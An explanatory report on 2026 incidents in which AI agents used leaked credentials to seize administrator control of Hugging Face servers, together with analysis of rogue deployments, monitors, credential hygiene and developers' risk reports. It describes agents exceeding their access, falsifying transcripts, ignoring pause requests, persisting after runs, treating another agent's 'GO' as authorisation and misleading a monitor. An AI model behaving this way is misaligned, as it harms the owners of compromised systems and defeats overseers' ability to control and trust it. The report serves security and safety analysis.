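| Live access to something critical | Many idle agents and leaked keys still have working access, and leaked credentials helped agents into Hugging Face | How many such credentials reach systems that the public depends on |
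| An agent able to use it | Agents took administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face servers | Whether agents could do the same to a power grid or a bank, or with normal safeguards on |
| Slow detection | OpenAI needed 11 days and Hugging Face about two | Whether agents could stay hidden from people who are actively looking for them |
| No fast withdrawal | Some deleted keys work for more than 20 minutes, and OpenAI's agents regained access after a clean-up | Whether agents could keep running after their operator shuts down the machines and models they use |

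There is some early evidence that agents hide their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified records so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring software, not people. But more extensive falsification would have been harder to find. An operator who needs to know what an agent did should therefore rely on logs kept by the systems it called, as long as the agent can't edit those too.

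The idea that agents could sustain themselves has less support. An agent normally stops when its operator shuts down the machines it runs on or cuts off its access to a model. In theory, an agent with access to money and computing could rent its own machines and keep running. It would also need a copy of its model, or access to one through somebody else's account, and a way to avoid being noticed.

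Agents have done parts of this. In July, OpenAI's agents took over computing resources rented by another company's customer and used them as a base for later attacks. Some set up automatic triggers that sent information to the other agents after their own runs had ended. Mythos 5 tried to find money online to pay for a phone number, but failed. OpenAI's agents still depended on models that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI doesn't mention any agent copying a model in its account.

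METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to a direct assessment. With access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to find and remove it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, David Rein tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company and found overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that nobody monitored, but he also found the models "comically bad" at important parts of the work.

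That assessment covers models from before the July incident, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Planning for agents that are harder to remove is reasonable, but no published case shows one earning enough to cover its own costs.

Some experts think the danger is much closer. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks a group of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. By his own account, the main differences were that the July agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those differences are large, so the incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate an intrusion but weak evidence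 that they would try to seize power.

### The case for ordinary credential hygiene

Many security specialists see little here that is new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques were ordinary and that defenders already know how to counter them by isolating any system that runs untrusted code, giving each program as little access as possible, keeping credentials short-lived and watching for programs that behave strangely. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar also considers the Hugging Face breach more a matter of containment than of a new kind of attacker.

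The evidence supports much of this. If the owners of the 14 exposed credentials had revoked them, the agents would have lost their easiest way in. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. An operator with limited time and money will probably get more from these basic measures than from any defence designed specifically for AI.

But the fixes worked less well after the agents got inside. OpenAI's clean-up in early July delayed them by only a few days. SANS also finds some reassurance in benchmarks in which the strongest models solve only 10% to 20% of exploitation tasks. Those scores are less reassuring when hundreds of agents share their discoveries, because all of them can use what one agent finds.

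SANS advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until an independent party had corroborated it. Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated the agents' behaviour, with one correction. SANS, following the first account, wrote that the models had gone after the test's answers, but the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Someone trying to predict which outside systems the agents might attack would have had little reason to consider that aim.

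### Agents that choose their own routes

Because agents pick their own steps, they can change plans as soon as a better route appears. In July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some time, over 90% soon took part. According to Willison's timeline, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

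Human intruders also choose their own routes, and the July agents weren't always efficient. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. The attacking agent that Microsoft reported was taking data within five minutes, but OpenAI's agents had been communicating for more than two days before breaking into Hugging Face. Their numbers probably mattered more than any one agent's speed, because they could try many routes at once and share whatever worked.

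Agents also start from a better position than most intruders. OpenAI had given these agents machines, computing time and access to an internal service before anything went wrong. A company that checks outsiders carefully but trusts its own software could miss the early signs of trouble.

Familiar measures remain useful with agents, but people have less time to carry them out. The attack on Hugging Face continued through a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A fast agent can do a lot in that time, so it would be safer for software to suspend any agent with access to something critical first and let a person decide whether to restore it. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate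 work, which may be unacceptable if the agent helps to run a hospital.

### Models that respect limits nobody enforces

A well-behaved agent would stop using a key on 1 April because the work had ended, even if the key was still valid. This would help most with rules that software can't check, such as a ban on signing contracts. It would also protect an operator who had forgotten a credential.

Some models do respect such limits. A few of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. When Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

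A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on. If ten agents each had an independent 30% chance of crossing a line, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one did. The simulation was designed to tempt the models, so these figures aren't a forecast for ordinary work. But an operator with thousands of agents needs a very low rate, because a single agent can do the damage.

A model also has to recognise that a limit applies. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures but now considers them misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's newer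 monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation. It seems to have understood that it needed permission, but not who could give it. A system that required signed approvals would have rejected the message.

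OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test when it ran them with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. That improvement came from what OpenAI put around the model, so it supports the case for outside controls at least as much as for better-aligned models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to estimate the overall danger. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. If such misalignment does exist, the report claims only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide for security professionals, notes that the company raised its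 rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts, but did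 neither.

If the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, a more capable model can raise it even when the credentials stay the same. A leftover key that one model could do little with might give its successor a way into other systems. An operator who upgrades an agent's model should review the agent's access and repeat the stop drill, even if the new model is better behaved.
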